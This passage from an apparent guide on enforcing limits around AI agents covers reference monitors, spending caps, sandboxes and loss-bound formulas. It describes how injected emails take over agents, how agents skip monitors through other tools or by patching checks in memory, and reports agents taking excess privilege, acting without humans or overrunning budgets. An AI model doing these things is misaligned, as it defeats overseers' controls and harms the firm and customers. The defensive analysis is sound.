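People can also gain access to files through a program that has more permissions than they do. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and destroyed the billing information.

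The compiler held permissions from two sources, its owner and its user, and could not specify which it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises access to it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write there. A user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

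The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler because it uses the shop's permissions while reading instructions from strangers. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the agent may use the particular values in a call, such as the amount or the recipient. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the standard code carried it out.

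An inventory entry such as "can use the refund tool" is too vague. It should list the values that the enforcer accepts in each field, and mark any field as unlimited if nothing checks it.

A confused deputy may also be further downstream. Suppose the shop's accounts software automatically pays invoices sent from the shop's own email addresses. The refund agent has no direct access to that software, but it can email it an invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two maps, one of how authority passes between users, agents and tools, and one of where content comes from and where it can go. The invoice's route from the agent to the accounts software would appear only on the second map.

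### Why no general method can complete the list

Following an agent's effects gets harder if permissions can change. An agent that can create accounts or grant access can add new paths while the analyst is still tracing the old ones. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can determine, for every set of permission rules, whether a right could ever reach someone who didn't already have it.

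Their model is a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file or another subject. A cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

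The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next square. If a square contains the symbol X, its subject holds a right named X over itself. The subject for the square the machine is reading also holds a right named after the machine's state, say q.

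Each instruction then becomes a command. Suppose that when the machine reads X in state q, it should write Y, move one square to the right and enter state p. The matching command checks for q and X, deletes both, and gives the current subject the access right Y and the next subject the access right p. If the machine has reached the end of the tape used so far, another command creates a new subject. The access right named after the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible.

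The theorem still allows a proof that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues stressed this, and Miller and Shapiro note that readers often get it wrong. If every command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide whether a system is safe, though such systems are too simple to be realistic. An algorithm can also decide this if no command can create anything, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

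### A permission system that can be checked

The take-grant model avoids the problem by fixing the rules in advance. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a graph in which arrows show who holds which rights over what. Rights can change in only four ways:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
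- Create: a subject can create something new and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its own rights.

A designer can't add commands, so the Turing machine construction doesn't work here. Subjects can create any number of new things, but creation alone gives them no rights over anything that already exists. To find out whether a subject can obtain a right, an algorithm looks for a suitable chain of take and grant arrows linking the subject to a holder of that right. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* that answering this kind of question takes only linear time, so doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the work.

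Suppose the refund agent had the take right over the shop's website software, which can write to the price list. The agent could take that write right for itself and cut every price to one cent. An analyst who looked only at the agent's own permissions would miss this, but a search of the graph would find it. If the subjects at both ends of an arrow cooperate, rights can also travel backward along it, so the arrow's direction gives little protection.

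Information can spread even when access rights don't, as when someone shows a colleague a confidential document. Bishop uses separate rules to trace who can read what others write. The analyst has to apply these rules too, because the refund agent's emails pass on information without passing on rights.

To get a list that an algorithm can complete, a deployer therefore has to restrict the permission system. The shop can fix the agent's set of tools and prevent it from creating credentials, granting access or installing software. Any helper agents it can start should get only permissions it already has and share its limits. Updates can undo these restrictions without anyone noticing. OpenAI warns that a read-only connection to another service may gain the ability to make changes after an update, so it advises blocking new actions until someone has reviewed them.

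Even then, the analysis covers only the model of the system. Bishop calls a real system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model. A map of intended rights wouldn't have shown the path that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face.

Some researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from similar mathematics. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that if an agent can run programs on a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can always predict whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting memory and running time makes the question decidable, but still impractical to answer in general. *SoK* (2025), which also treats agent behaviour as undecidable, concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance.

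A worst-case bound doesn't require predicting what the agent will do, so that conclusion goes too far. A prepaid balance limits spending no matter which program the agent runs. The proof does rule out building the list by sorting all possible programs into safe and dangerous ones. If an agent can run code, the analyst should list every file, credential and network address its computer can reach, and assume that some program will misuse them. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the analyst should make a joint list for agents that can affect one another.

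### The refund agent's worst actions

The refund agent can't run code or change permissions, so its direct actions fit in a short table.

| Action | Enforced limit | Worst single use | Can the shop undo it? | Where the effect can spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | $200 each, 30 an hour, $5,000 a calendar day | $200 goes to an attacker | Only within two hours, so not over the weekend | The attacker's bank account |
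| Open a customer record | 500 a day | The agent obtains a customer's private details to pass on | Not once they have left the shop | Anyone the agent can email |
| Send an email | 300 a day | The message defrauds a customer, makes a binding promise or persuades a colleague to pay | Not reliably | Customers, staff, suppliers and their software |

Only the refund row has a price so far. The shop can price the record row by estimating what one leaked record would cost, including the cost to the customer if the ceiling covers it. The email row is much harder to price because the damage depends on what readers do next, and the loss from free text may have no finite bound. The loss over the whole weekend depends on how the limits combine with the 72-hour halting time.

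## Enforcing limits outside the agent

The figures in the refund agent's table hold only if the enforcer blocks any refund that would take the day's total past $5,000, whatever the agent does. In 1972, computer scientists worked out what such a component needs, for a different kind of untrusted user.

### Three requirements for an enforcer

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that studied the problem. The panel assumed that a user with legitimate access might be hostile and could run any program, which is close to assuming a compromised agent. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor had to meet three requirements:

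- Every attempt goes through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement supports the other two, because nobody can be sure that a mechanism always runs and always works unless they have examined all of it. Anderson also specified that if the checks are off for certain programs, those programs become part of the monitor and have to meet the same requirements.

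A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the hardware check switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to check completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

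Saltzer and Schroeder explain in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that ordinary use won't reveal the flaws in a large monitor because ordinary users don't try improper paths. The shop could pay refunds for a year without learning that its enforcer accepts a refund of minus $200, which would lower the day's running total and make room for another real refund.

### Why a limit in the prompt or the agent's process fails

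Suppose the shop writes "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions. The model's output depends on both that sentence and the customer's email, so a stranger's email can change whether the rule has any effect, and nobody can inspect billions of model parameters to rule this out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time. An attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. The same problem arises if a second model watches the first.

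A check in ordinary code is more reliable, but it is still vulnerable if it runs in the same process as the agent, meaning the same running program and memory. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, point out that an agent able to run Python code can replace a checking function in memory with one that approves everything. The refund agent can't run code, so it would first need to find a flaw in the surrounding software. But that software also processes strangers' emails, and an attacker would look for a flaw in that processing.

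Moving the check to a separate service isn't enough either if the agent's software chooses when to consult it. Dobrin and Chmiel describe a design from a Microsoft community blog in which an outside service decides whether an action is allowed, but the design relies on the agent's software to ask and to obey the answer. They also mention an agent that avoided a check on its output by taking the action through a different tool. The shop can prevent this by giving the payment key only to the enforcer, so that an agent that skips the enforcer can't pay.

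The enforcer also has to receive each action in a form its rules can apply to. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a refund limit can't be written as a rule about clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that checks the web requests the clicks produce, because those requests identify the operation. OpenAI similarly advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which for a refund is the payment itself.

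### Failing closed

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse access unless a rule permits it, an idea they say E. Glaser suggested in 1965. If the shop's staff forget to list a permitted operation, the agent can't do its work and somebody complains. If they instead keep a list of forbidden operations and forget one, nobody may notice until the agent uses it.

Failing closed applies the same default to breakdowns. Dobrin and Chmiel describe it at two levels. For a single request, the action doesn't happen if the enforcer is unreachable, returns an error or sends a reply with an invalid signature. For the whole system, the agent won't start without a working enforcer and stops acting if it loses contact with one.

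The shop's enforcer also has to record each refund before paying it, so that a crash between the two steps can't leave a paid refund uncounted and let the day's total exceed $5,000. A crash may still waste some of the day's allowance on a refund that was never paid. The enforcer must check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, when the total stands at $4,800, two $200 requests arriving together could both pass the check and bring it to $5,200. If the payment company doesn't reply, the enforcer has to treat the refund as paid until the company confirms that it wasn't.

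Failing closed causes more outages. An attacker who can overload the enforcer can stop every refund, and the shop should count the hours of interruption toward its ceiling if the ceiling covers them. Some machines also shouldn't stop when the enforcer fails. If an agent controls a cooling pump, separate equipment has to keep the pump running at a safe setting.

### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, as well as mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. AECL decided not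 to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered an X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly changed it to an electron treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, the software missed changes made during most of that time. The screen showed the corrected treatment, but some of the machine's settings were still for X-rays. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The machine paused and reported an underdose, so the operator, who was used to harmless pauses, pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the clinic died after the same thing happened in April.

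The Therac-20's software contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew on his department's Therac-20 whenever a new class of students started using it. He traced the blown fuses to unusual ways of editing a treatment. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error that killed people on the Therac-25 only blew fuses on the Therac-20.

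In its safety analysis, AECL had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number or accounting for programming errors. In January 1987, a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. According to Leveson and Turner, the US Food and Drug Administration then concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. It demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable that positions equipment in the beam. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

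In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson reports that software still often replaces hardware interlocks in aircraft, medical devices and weapons. An AI agent's enforcer is also nearly always software, so it can contain the same kinds of errors, including the timing error that lets two refunds pass at once. But it can still be independent of the agent. The Therac-20's circuits were effective because they stopped the beam without any help from the faulty program.

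### Spending caps and payment mandates

A spending cap is the easiest limit to turn into a bound. The shop could pay refunds from a separate account and top it up to $5,000 each morning. The bank would then enforce the cap even if the shop's own software miscounted the refunds. Automatic top-ups whenever the balance ran low would remove the cap.

A spending cap doesn't control who receives the money or what a payment commits the firm to. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which wasn't part of its task. A limit on each payment wouldn't cover what the firm owes later under that contract.

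Payment mandates can add conditions of this kind. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases made by agents, with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In AP2, a mandate is a cryptographically signed record that travels with the transaction. A guide to AP2 from the vendor Zinc lists what a user can specify in advance, such as a total of $500, a category of goods, an expiry date and a set of approved merchants. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes one mandate for the purchase and a linked one for the payment. It also sets out which party must verify what, and how the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

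The signature doesn't block a payment by itself. Somebody has to refuse transactions that break the terms, and somebody has to keep the running total. If ten merchants each accepted a $500 mandate without knowing about the other nine, the user could lose $5,000. The signed evidence might help recover the money, but a worst-case bound can't assume that the user wins the dispute.

### Rate limits and expiring credentials

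A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time, so it bounds the loss only in combination with the halting time. It is mainly useful for giving people time to react. The refund agent's limit of 30 refunds an hour gives them very little, because 25 refunds of $200 use up the day's $5,000 within an hour. A limit on the number of actions also doesn't account for how much harm each one does, and if it applies to each agent separately, ten agents can do ten times as much.

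A scoped credential works only for specified operations, and a short-lived one soon expires. OpenAI describes a system in which each user request creates a token tied to that task. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each for a specific resource and action. A separate service stores the long-lived passwords and keeps them out of the text the model reads.

A stolen key that expires after 15 minutes soon becomes useless. But a compromised agent that is still running can request another, so expiry limits the loss only once someone stops the renewals, and even then the last key works until it expires. If staff take 20 minutes to notice an attack and stop renewals, the halting time is up to 35 minutes.

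The agent shouldn't choose the scope of its own credentials. Li and Zhao cite tests in which leading models, even when not under attack, kept to the least privilege they needed in fewer than 15% of requests. One reason is that broad tools are easier to call, since they require few or no details, while a narrow tool usually requires some, such as which folder or account to use.

### Protecting stored data

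An agent with read-only access can't damage data, but it can still leak it. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open a folder in three ways: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The third option prevents the agent from deleting a file, but if it can overwrite the file, it may still be able to erase the contents.

Such rules also depend on the enforcer checking the right location. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location on the disk, so a link inside an approved folder can lead to files outside it. Anthropic warns that the enforcer has to follow the link before it checks the location.

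Backups can limit the remaining damage if the agent can't change or delete them. A separate system should make the copies, using credentials that the agent's software never holds, and nothing the agent can call should be able to delete a copy early. The loss is then limited to the changes made since the last good copy, plus the cost of restoring it.

Finding an undamaged backup can be difficult if the damage was subtle. Suppose a shop keeps nightly backups for 30 days and discovers that its software has been corrupting customers' addresses for 40 days, so every remaining backup contains wrong addresses. The shop has to keep backups for longer than damage could go unnoticed, but there may be no clear limit on how long small changes scattered through a large database could go unnoticed.

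### Delays, approvals and classifiers

A delay gives people a chance to cancel an action before it takes effect. For example, the enforcer could hold each refund in a queue for 24 hours. To cap the loss when nobody checks the queue, each refund must lapse unless somebody releases it, although this makes honest customers wait longer. If refunds go ahead by default, an attacker can wait for a holiday weekend, as with the payment company's two-hour cancellation period. The agent must also have no way to edit the queue or mark its own requests as approved.

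The limit still depends on the person who releases the refunds. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often users were wrong. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted the agent more often. Noticing when to interrupt gets harder when one person runs several agents.

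Anthropic has since handed some of these approvals to a classifier, a model that judges whether a command is safe. It catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than it should, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. The classifier makes harm less likely but doesn't limit its size. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 61%. An adversary who learns what the classifier misses could succeed much more often. When calculating the worst case, the analyst should therefore assume that both the classifier and the person approve the harmful action.

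### Sandboxes and virtual machines

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program. A virtual machine is a stronger version, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Either can limit which files, programs and network connections the agent's code can reach, but the agent can still damage or misuse anything inside, including any folder or password that someone puts there. In a May 2026 account, Anthropic describes three products with this boundary in different places.

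Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code on the company's own servers and keeps the files only for that session. The code runs inside gVisor, an established tool for isolating programs from the server's operating system. The code cannot access the user's computer, which keeps the possible damage small but also limits the work it can do.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer. At first it could read files freely but needed approval to write to them, run commands or use the network. Users tired of the requests within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside its workspace and blocks network access by default. The agent could do most of its work within these limits without asking, so permission requests fell by 84%.

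However, a program outside this sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can get a command to run without the sandbox, so the enforcer isn't always invoked. Outside researchers found a similar gap at startup. A project folder can contain settings that run a command, and Claude Code processed these before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Someone who opened a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's code. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws and fixed them by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the project.

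Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge whether a command is safe. It uses a virtual machine that can access only a settings folder and the folder the user selects, while passwords stay outside. In the original version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside component could grant it an exception. But the product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the software that runs the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

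Anthropic also moved local connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. The analyst therefore has to list separately what each connector can do. In addition, a company's security software can't monitor live activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve records afterwards, but they may take longer to notice an attack, which would lengthen the halting time.

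### Lists of approved destinations

An allowlist names the network addresses that an agent may contact, and the enforcer blocks all others. It limits where the agent can send data directly, but not what happens at an approved address or, without a separate cap, how much data goes there. An attack exploited this gap by making Claude Cowork leak documents through Anthropic's own address, and Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to use everything reachable at that address.

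Anthropic's fix checks whose credentials a request carries as well as where it is going. A small program inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic and passes on only those with the session's token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic couldn't do this on its servers, because a request from Claude Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's software.

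Anthropic found that established tools such as gVisor and the virtual machine software were dependable, while code it had written itself, such as the program that enforced the allowlist, failed. This is one company's experience, but it makes sense, since many more people have examined and attacked the established tools. It gives the shop a reason to use a spending limit offered by the bank or payment company, where one exists, before writing its own.

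### What a machine-checked proof covers

Engineers can sometimes prove that part of an enforcer works. Dobrin and Chmiel did this for their Unfireable Safety Kernel, a program that authorises an AI system's actions. They work at ARYA Labs, which uses the kernel to control its own self-modifying AI system, so they have an interest in its success. The code is public, and others can repeat the proof. They argue that an enforcer for such systems needs four properties:

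- It runs in a separate process that the AI can't change.
- It sits on the only path from the AI to any consequential action.
- It fails closed, both for single requests and for the whole system.
- Each allowed action leaves a signed entry in a log that outsiders can verify, and the signatures include one from a key that the enforcer doesn't hold.

The first two correspond to Anderson's requirements that nobody can tamper with the monitor and that every attempt goes through it. His requirement that the monitor be small isn't among the four. The log can expose a corrupted kernel that has started to approve everything, but only after the first harmful actions. It may therefore shorten the halting time, but it can't prevent the losses before then.

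The central proof concerns a circuit breaker, a component that sits between the AI and the kernel. When the kernel stops responding, the breaker fails closed, refusing all requests for a set period. It then lets one trial request through to check whether the kernel has recovered. The breaker decides whether to allow a request based on which of three states it is in, whether the waiting period has ended, and whether a trial request is already under way. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible cases. Dobrin and Chmiel used a verification tool called Kani to prove that the production code makes the right decision in all of them. They used another tool, Z3, to prove that a mathematical model of the wider system also fails closed.

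The proofs are valid but cover only a small part of the system. An ordinary test can also cover 12 cases, and Dobrin and Chmiel include one that does. They tested the code that verifies signatures, maintains the log and decides which actions the policy allows, but did not prove it correct. The proof about the breaker also assumes that the breaker receives correct information about whether the kernel is responding. The proofs cannot show that the AI has no other path to an action, because that depends on how each operator sets up the network and stores the keys.

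For those parts, the evidence comes from tests. On a copy of ARYA Labs' production system, a purpose-built adversary attempted 1,000 changes to the system's own components. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the kill switch on, it refused all 300 further attempts. These results cover only the kinds of attack Dobrin and Chmiel thought to include, and they have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment. After they rewrote the kernel in another programming language, their sampled tests also missed nine differences in behaviour that the first full daily comparison later found.

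Even a flawless kernel of this kind would leave the refund agent with some risks. It controls actions and doesn't evaluate text, so it could limit how many emails the agent sends but wouldn't detect a fraudulent promise in one of them. It also enforces whatever policy the operator signs. If someone at the shop entered the daily refund limit as $50,000 by mistake, the kernel would allow refunds up to that amount.

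## Adding up losses over time and across agents

The refund agent's limits each apply to a single action, an hour or a day, but an incident can last longer. The shop therefore has to work out how much the agent could do within the halting time and what that would cost in total.

### The formula

For one kind of action, such as paying a refund, let c be the most a single action can cost, r the number of actions the enforcer allows per hour, and T the halting time in hours. Let b be the number of actions allowed in each budget period, such as a calendar day, and k the largest number of budget periods that an incident of length T can overlap.

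Before anyone stops it, the agent can take at most r × T actions. It can also take at most b actions in each of k periods, or b × k in total. Both limits apply, so the smaller one decides:

loss from one kind of action ≤ c × min(r × T, b × k)

Adding these amounts over all kinds of action gives a worst-case loss bound for the incident:

total loss ≤ Σ cᵢ × min(rᵢ × T, bᵢ × kᵢ)

If a kind of action has only an hourly limit or only a budget, that one limit has to bound its losses. If it has neither, its losses have no finite bound.

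Researchers have proved simpler versions. *λ_A* (2026), which models agents in a small programming language, limits an agent's running cost to its maximum number of steps times the highest cost of a step. An agent limited to 20 steps, each costing at most $0.01, can't cost more than $0.20 to run. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares credentials that expire after a set time with credentials that expire after a set number of uses. In his simulation, an agent making 100 calls per time step made 6,000 unauthorised calls after its access was supposed to end, because its credential lasted another 60 steps. With a credential good for 50 uses, it made 50. A faster agent would have made more unauthorised calls with the timed credential, but still only 50 with the use-limited one. Both figures leave out everything the agent did before somebody decided to revoke its credential.

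### The refund agent's total

With only the hourly limit, the agent could pay 30 × 72 = 2,160 refunds of $200 in 72 hours, or $432,000. This assumes the enforcer allows at most 30 refunds in any 60-minute period. If its counter reset on the hour instead, a 72-hour incident starting at half past could overlap 73 clock hours, allowing another 30 refunds, or $6,000.

The daily cap of $5,000 allows 25 refunds of $200. A 72-hour attack can span four calendar days, so the refund loss can reach $20,000 rather than $15,000. For example, an attack from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 p.m. on Monday can use the allowances for Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday. In general, an incident can span as many calendar days as its length in days, rounded up, plus one.

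| Halting time | Hourly limit alone | Calendar days touched | Daily cap alone | Refund loss, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $6,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 12 hours | $72,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 48 hours | $288,000 | 3 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 72 hours | $432,000 | 4 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The shop could avoid the extra day by capping refunds at $5,000 in any 24-hour period, which would lower the 72-hour figure to $15,000. Many real limits instead reset at fixed times. The broker Matrix Executions (2022) rejects a client's orders once they reach a daily limit and restores the limit overnight. A client whose trading system malfunctions late one afternoon and keeps going the next morning could use two days' limits within a few trading hours.

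The agent can open 500 customer records a day, or 2,000 over four calendar days. If all of them leak, at an assumed cost of $200 each, the loss is $400,000. Adding the $20,000 in refunds brings the total to $420,000. Halving the refund cap would lower the total by only $10,000, while halving the record limit would lower it by $200,000.

The agent can also send 1,200 emails over the four days, and there is still no dollar estimate of the losses these could cause. So $420,000 is a subtotal, and the shop can't compare it with its ceiling as if it were the whole bound.

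It also covers only one incident. If the shop restarts the agent without fixing the weakness, the attacker can take it over again. A shop that allows two restarts a year has to plan for three incidents, or $1.26 million before counting emails.

### When adding gives too much or too little

Suppose two kinds of action cause losses X and Y, and the total loss is X + Y. The sum of the separate maximums is always a safe upper bound on the total, because max(X + Y) ≤ max X + max Y. This bound is higher than necessary if no single course of action can reach both maximums.

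Adding up caps often overstates the possible loss when actions draw on the same resource. Suppose the agent could also pay for return postage, up to $5,000 a day, and both tools drew on one account that the shop topped up to $6,000 each morning. The caps would add up to $40,000 over four days, but the account could lose only $24,000. Similarly, if the shop had only 1,200 customers, the leak would cost at most $240,000, since leaking the same record twice reveals nothing new.

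The sum is too low when actions do more harm together than separately. An analyst might assign zero loss to opening a record, because the data stays inside the agent, and zero loss to an email that contains no customer data. Adding the two would give zero for a leak that could cost $400,000. The shop avoids this by pricing every record the agent opens as if it had leaked. More generally, an analyst can list a harmful combination as another kind of action, with its own cost and limit.

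Finding all the combinations is laborious. Three tools form three pairs, but twenty form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Muruaga proves that an enforcer can prevent harmful outcomes of this sort by refusing any action that would complete a forbidden pair. The proof assumes that the list of forbidden pairs includes at least one necessary pair for every such outcome, and that the enforcer decides on actions one at a time. The enforcer can't block a combination that was left off the list.

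Two losses can also do extra harm if together they bankrupt the firm. A firm with $500,000 in reserves can survive one loss of $300,000 but not two. If the loss ceiling covers customers' losses, the analyst has to add what customers would lose in the bankruptcy.

### Forty copies of the agent

Suppose the shop runs 40 copies of the agent, each with its own limits. An attacker who finds an email that takes over one copy can send the same email to the other 39. It will probably work on them too, because they have the same model and instructions. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many agents fail together because they share a model, prompt, update or attacker. The refund loss becomes 40 × $20,000, or $800,000. If the shop has at least 80,000 customers, the record loss becomes $16 million.

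Copies of an agent can all change their behaviour at once even without an attacker. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to outages. In November 2025, the company moved it to a newer Claude model without changing its tools, permissions or prompt. During an incident, the agent found the cause, saw that no human had arrived, and asked a second agent with access to the code to write a fix. It had never done this before. No harm followed because a person reviewed the fix before it took effect, but the same update would have given every copy of the agent the same new behaviour.

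Forty copies of an agent are very unlikely to fail in the same week if they fail independently, but a shared weakness could make them all fail together. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of causing a $20,000 loss, so the expected loss for all 40 is $8,000 a year. If failures are independent, more than three copies fail in only about one year in 1,500, so the total rarely exceeds $60,000. If one shared weakness causes every failure, the expected loss is still $8,000, but it comes from a 1% chance a year of losing $800,000.

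The statistics of averages show why running more copies doesn't help. Let σ be the standard deviation of one copy's yearly loss, and ρ the correlation between the losses of any two copies. For n copies, the average loss per copy has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Here σ is about $1,990. With no correlation between copies, the standard deviation of the average loss across 40 copies falls to about $315. With a correlation ρ of 0.1, it is about $700, and adding more copies can't bring it below $629. With perfect correlation, it stays at $1,990. A record of unrelated mistakes can't establish that ρ is low, because an attacker can raise ρ by sending the same email to every copy. An insurer covering many firms that use the same model has a similar problem.

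The shop can instead put a single cap on all the copies combined. If the payment account pays out no more than $25,000 in refunds per calendar day, the four-day loss can't exceed $100,000, whichever copies the attacker controls.

| Copies | Refund loss with separate caps only | Refund loss with a shared cap as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 40 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
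| 200 | $4,000,000 | $100,000 |

The drawback is that five compromised copies could use up the whole day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting. The records need their own shared cap, because a limit on refunds does not stop a leak.

### Keeping a shared budget

Agents can overspend a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gives the example of two agents that each spend 6 from a budget of 10. Neither has overspent by its own count, but together they have spent 12.

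Telling agents their combined total may not keep them within a shared limit. Heng tested teams of three agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, on a task that allowed each team 20 commands. The teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four out of five when Heng showed them the running count. They stayed within it in all five only when the software around them kept the count and refused the 21st command. Five runs are too few to estimate how often such teams overspend.

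The shop could also divide the $25,000 into 40 separate allowances of $625. The copies wouldn't need to coordinate, but a busy copy could run out while others had money left. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show that this problem is hard to avoid when a network fault splits a system in two. If both halves can spend the same unallocated money, they may spend it twice, so either the budget has to be divided in advance or some spending has to wait until the connection returns.

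Simultaneous requests can still break the cap if the enforcer doesn't check the total and reserve the money in one step, and the overshoot grows with the number of copies. If all 40 copies request a $200 refund at once when the day's total is $24,800, the total can reach $32,800. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this fault with agents that shared a budget for model use. They overspent in all 30 runs when nothing locked the budget during the check, and in none of 30 when the software locked it properly. Khan also collected 63 reports of agents overrunning their budgets from public discussions of 21 software projects, but because he searched for such failures, the collection doesn't show how common they are.

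The enforcer has to count an unanswered payment as paid because the payment may have gone through even if the reply was lost. In Zhu and Wang's example, two workers may each make one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its request, but the reply never arrives, so the controlling software treats the payment as failed and returns the allowance to the pool. B uses it for a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments on a budget of two.

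Ordinary software can guard against duplicates by giving each request an identifier and reusing it on every retry. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might split the request in two or use a different tool, and the new requests wouldn't match the old identifier.

An attacker can also get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If refunds above $200 need a manager's approval, the attacker can take $5,000 in 25 refunds of $200 without approval, and only a limit on the total would prevent this.

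An agent that can create other agents can multiply its limits. Suppose an agent and each of its copies can start one new copy an hour, and every new copy gets its own $5,000 daily cap. The number of agents doubles hourly, so after ten hours there are 1,024, with a combined allowance of more than $5 million a day. To prevent this, the enforcer has to take each new agent's allowance out of its creator's. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, does this, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could give another agent minus $50 and end up with $150. The developers have since fixed the error. Zhu and Wang also warn that when a helper works for two agents, the software could count one allowance twice if it reaches the helper by two routes.

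### Measuring the halting time

The formula needs the longest time the shop's staff could take to shut the agent down, including at night, on holidays and on days when the person with the password is ill. If a test at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday takes 20 minutes, that figure may be too low.

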